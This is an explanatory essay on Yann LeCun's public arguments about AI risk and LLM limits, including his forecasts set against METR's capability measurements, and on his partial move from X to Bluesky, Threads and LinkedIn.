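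Steven Byrnes wrote *Munk AI debate* (2023) after LeCun defended his views in a public debate. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, and Byrnes thinks the method would fail. This is a more useful disagreement than one over a general feeling of confidence, because researchers can at least examine a proposed design.

LeCun told Yudkowsky, who has no degree, that scientists learn to avoid fooling themselves by doing a PhD and getting their work through peer review. But Hinton and Bengio had done both. In a Facebook discussion that month, LeCun said he thought neither of them saw a significant probability that AI would kill us all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrected him: Hinton had called it "not inconceivable", and Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause. The following month, Hinton and Bengio both signed a statement that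 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Some critics misread LeCun as well. Mowshowitz softened a line after a reader objected that LeCun had not said the threat was zero. Another reader asked for more charity towards LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had sketched a plan for safe AI and saw safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft reliable. But Mowshowitz accused LeCun of bad faith and promised not to write about him again unless his views or his importance changed substantially, so LeCun lost at least one reader who was willing to answer him in detail.

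### Marcus's complaint

Marcus, by contrast, complains that LeCun attacked his ideas and later adopted them. They were once on good terms. Before a debate at New York University in 2017, Marcus sent LeCun a list of points he thought they agreed on, and LeCun quickly confirmed it. On 2 January 2018 Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. LeCun called it "mostly wrong", and what Marcus calls the "Twitter Wars" began.

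Marcus had long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. He also wanted systems to have world models, which are internal models of how things work. LeCun later joined a company that works on reasoning and world models. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus wrote that LeCun's "180 is now complete" and that the company's mission closely resembled a blueprint Marcus had published in 2020.

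Marcus has a good case about the limits of LLMs. In November 2023 LeCun wrote that scaling them up was bringing diminishing returns and that the next leap needed a new architecture, but insisted, "No wall." He had accepted much of Marcus's diagnosis while rejecting his slogan about a wall. The claim that LeCun completely reversed his position is weaker. He had doubted that scaling would be enough since at least 2020, and in the 2023 post he said deep learning would remain the foundation. Marcus wrote only that the company "sounds like" a neurosymbolic one.

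### Planning and reasoning, three years on

LeCun's February 2023 list was a defensible description of the LLMs of the day. In March he gave a mathematical reason to expect their problems to last. An LLM writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

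The formula is correct, but it assumes that the error rate stays the same and that a model never recovers from a mistake. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* includes a small chess test. GPT-4 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 and played good, legal moves for significantly longer, but it still eventually lost track of the board.

That autumn LeCun wrote that LLMs had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities" and predicted that making them bigger and training them on more data would not fix this. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published evidence against his prediction on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The paper estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 the figure was about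 an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, largely about software, the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A system that could not plan, or could not recover from its mistakes, would not finish work of that length half the time. LeCun can reply that developers did more than make the models bigger. They also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them use tools and reason at length before answering. His narrow claim about size and data may therefore still be correct. But his posts badly misled anyone who relied on them to predict what LLM-based systems would soon do.

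He has since softened his position without saying so. According to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24, he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI merely replays what humanity already knows, "except for mathematics and software development". That is a large exception, because those two fields are among the most dependent on long chains of reasoning. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still thinks LLMs are a dead end. He may yet be right about the route to human-level AI, but because he stated his forecast without a probability, it is hard to tell how far he has moved.

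### Why he does it

In late 2024, the journalist Kara Swisher called him the most entertaining person on social media and read out some of his political posts in On With Kara Swisher's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Makes the Case for Open Source*. One of the posts gave a reason for them: "You won't get me to stop fighting enemies of democracy." On AI, he says he wants to prevent harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed, the same complaint he had made to Yudkowsky three years earlier.

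He also believes that he speaks for colleagues who keep quiet. In autumn 2023 he claimed to share the opinion of the "*vast* majority" of AI scientists and engineers. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be …*, a post on the effective altruism site EA Forum, disputes this. It argues that the dominant expert view is uncertainty, with a decent chance of extreme danger. One reader commented that LeCun's Twitter persona "really gets under my skin", and that this was why they were studying his views.

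Some people in the field are grateful to him. In 2023 the user alex_peys wrote that many of them were too busy working on AI to debate it on Twitter, but that LeCun was "completely right", as he had been about his cake analogy and neural networks. Ojha, in *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*, defends him as a steady dissenter from his own industry who never called LLMs useless, only incomplete. That fairly summarizes his technical position, though many of his posts are harsher. LeCun has also answered strangers for years, which few scientists of his rank do, so his critics have far more claims to test.

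His manner had not softened by 1 October 2026, when Fortune published its interview with him. Forlini reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction and considered Amodei "deluded". According to Constantin, he also called effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, "super toxic". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes what he says, which is a different accusation from the one LeCun made in 2023, when he described Amodei as a lobbyist trying to capture regulation.

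## Did he leave X, and why did he say he would?

LeCun did not leave X. In late 2024 he announced that he would mostly stop posting there and use Threads and LinkedIn instead, but in mid-2026 he was still on X, replying often and criticising President Trump. The exact date and wording of the announcement are uncertain. It is also unclear whether he made exceptions, such as for replies or links, and what reasons he gave, if any.

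Many other people were leaving X at the time. Musk had campaigned for Trump and spent more than $250 million helping him win the election of 5 November 2024. The following week the Guardian said it would stop posting on X, citing conspiracy theories on the site and changes to its algorithm around the election, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is It Over Now* (2024). Fortune (2024) quotes a user who had tried to stay but said the atmosphere had "just become too toxic". Fortune also puts X's daily users at 162 million on election day, the highest figure of the year, compared with roughly 250 million in 2023, though the two numbers may not come from the same source. Rival networks were growing quickly, with Threads gaining more than 35 million sign-ups in November alone, according to Poynter (2024).

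In June, during his dispute with Musk, LeCun had made the same complaint about conspiracy theories as the Guardian. He probably still felt that way in November, but he had kept posting on X for months after June, so the complaint alone does not explain the timing. The election may have changed his mind.

His job at Meta may also have influenced his choice, since Meta owned Threads and stood to gain if well-known people moved there. But loyalty to Meta probably wasn't his main reason, because he also chose LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, and tried Bluesky, which competes directly with Threads.

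### Three weeks on Bluesky

Bluesky is a smaller network of short public posts. The Scholarly Kitchen reports that academics and journalists liked it partly because they believed no algorithm decided what they saw. On 24 November 2024 LeCun greeted the "bsky dwellers" with a photograph of the Whirlpool Galaxy, taken from a backyard in New Jersey. A copy of his account saved a year later shows nine posts of his own, the last on 15 December.

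He posted twice more within twenty minutes of the greeting. In one post, he recalled the 2016 slide on which he first compared intelligence to a cake. In the other, he called LLMs "smashing demonstrations" of self-supervised training, in which a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. He added that the models work only on sequences of separate symbols, such as words or the units of a protein. This is why he argues for a different design, one that can learn from video, which does not come in such symbols.

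Most of the remaining posts were links. He shared interviews he had given, a Washington Post editorial about AI in medicine and an Economist article about climate models. He also shared an Our World in Data article reporting that US airlines had carried passengers more than two light-years since their last crash. His final post was a clip of Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, listing the subjects LeCun had been right about.

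He doesn't answer an opponent in any of the nine posts, although the copy may leave out replies. He also posted only nine times in three weeks, whereas a year earlier he had been posting nearly five times a day on X. He did not explain why he stopped. He may have found too little to argue about, since so much of what he writes on X is in reply to somebody.

### Threads and LinkedIn

LeCun soon showed that he could make news without X. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model then available. LeCun wrote on Threads that the lesson was that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, and that people were wrong to conclude that China was overtaking the United States. News outlets repeated the remark widely. R1 was good evidence that an open model could catch up, but "overtaking" was too strong because R1 had not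 pulled ahead.

He was as harsh on Threads as on X. While he was still at Meta, a Threads user asked him whether Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," LeCun replied, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. He said Amodei either was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and thought that only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI.

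LeCun left out Amodei's own explanation, which is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for companies worried about safety to be among the leaders. There are good objections to this argument, including that acting on it speeds up the race, but a person can believe it without being corrupt or conceited.

On 19 November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, posting the same text on several networks. News reports cite different copies. Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years* cites Threads, The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* cites LinkedIn, and LexisNexis' *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun leaving for startup* cites his Facebook page. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) relies instead on a memo to his colleagues.

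LeCun wrote in the notice that his new company would continue his research on systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that Meta would be a partner. He called the creation of FAIR, Meta's research lab, his proudest non-technical achievement. Rumours had been circulating for days, as he acknowledged in the first line, so journalists were already looking for confirmation and it hardly mattered where he published it.

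Even a trivial post could become news. On 1 February 2026, a month after he left Meta, LeCun wrote "I use Gemini" on LinkedIn, with a smiling face, referring to Google's family of AI models. PPC Land's *Meta's former top AI scientist publicly endorses Google Gemini* (2026) treated this as a significant endorsement, noting that Gemini had 22% of global AI traffic in recent measurements. The post is weak evidence for that reading, since LeCun did not say what he used Gemini for or whether he thought it better than its rivals. It is also consistent with his criticism of LLMs, since he accepts that they are useful.

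### What he kept doing on X

He kept using X throughout this period. In April 2025 he posted there about Llama 4, Meta's new family of open models. In November, days before his departure notice, he told Senator Chris Murphy there that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him. In January 2026 he posted about politics and complained that X had restricted one of those posts, but he stayed. In March he announced AMI Labs on X, and by the middle of the year he was often replying to other users.

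An exception in his announcement might have covered his replies to a senator or a stranger. His post about launching his own company is harder to explain that way, since it was neither a reply nor about a minor matter.

He may still have posted less than before. The news site Digg published an automated tally of 35 of his X posts from June 2026. If those were all his posts that month, he averaged just over one a day, about a quarter of his rate in late 2023. But the tally may be incomplete, and his frequent replies in those months suggest that he posted more.

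Digg's tally put criticism of Trump at 58.9% of his topics. That is not a whole number of posts out of 35, so the software must have counted something else, perhaps several topics per post. The sample is small and covers one month, and an automated system can easily misread sarcasm, which LeCun uses a lot. Trump was probably a major subject for him on X that June, but the tally is not enough to conclude that politics had permanently replaced AI.

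LeCun came to use Musk's network for politics, even though Musk's politics may have helped to drive him away in 2024. He had said that year that nobody would get him to stop "fighting enemies of democracy", and many of the people he wanted to fight were on X.

### Why leaving was hard

Threads had more daily mobile users than X in January 2026, 141.5 million against 125 million, according to figures from the analytics firm Similarweb in Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). But LeCun wanted to reach particular people. Axios describes X as a live group chat for people obsessed with AI, who are a tiny part of its audience but include many of those building the technology. They announce models, argue over papers and say who is changing jobs, often before journalists report the news.

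AI researchers were already an influential group on Twitter when Musk bought it, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the boom that followed gave them much more to discuss. It is hard for any one of them to leave, because a researcher who moves to Threads alone loses the conversation with the others, even if most of them would also prefer to be somewhere else. They would all have to move at about the same time, and nobody is in a position to organise that.

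In September 2026, much of the debate about LeCun's own subject was still happening on X. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a post there and explained his worries about safety in a thread. Another Anthropic employee posted that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A view only means the post appeared on a screen, so far fewer people will have read the thread, but the two posts prompted a wave of news coverage about the dangers of AI. Anyone who wanted to dispute those claims in front of the same audience had to do it on X.

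Advocacy for open-source AI had also moved to X. Axios reports that researchers at Chinese labs use X to reach readers abroad, which has helped make open models popular. In July, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opened an account and posted in support of open models. Even Mark Zuckerberg, whose company owns Threads, began posting on X again in 2026, after leaving his account largely unused since 2009.

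From the start, some scientists had argued against leaving X. The Transmitter's *Huge influx of neuroscientists migrates to Bluesky* quotes Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who works on neuroscience and AI. In November 2024 he told his Bluesky readers that scientists had to defend public research funding on X, where people were questioning its value, rather than among those who already agreed. Another researcher, Mitchell, worried that moving to Bluesky meant "retreating to the ivory tower". LeCun has not given this as his reason for staying, but it fits his years of answering people who think he is wrong.

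The Guardian could leave more easily than LeCun. It said its business did not depend on posts going viral, and its readers could go straight to its website. LeCun has no such publication. Since the start of 2026 he has also had a young company to run, which needs staff, investors and attention, and much of the field looks for hiring and research news on X. He no longer works for the owner of Threads, so he has less reason to favour it. These reasons are inferred from his position, and he has not given them himself.

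A drawback of staying is that LeCun's arguments on X supply material to xAI, the Musk company he mocked in his fake job advertisement in 2024. xAI has bought X and said that it would combine the two firms' data, and its AI model, Grok, can follow what people post there.
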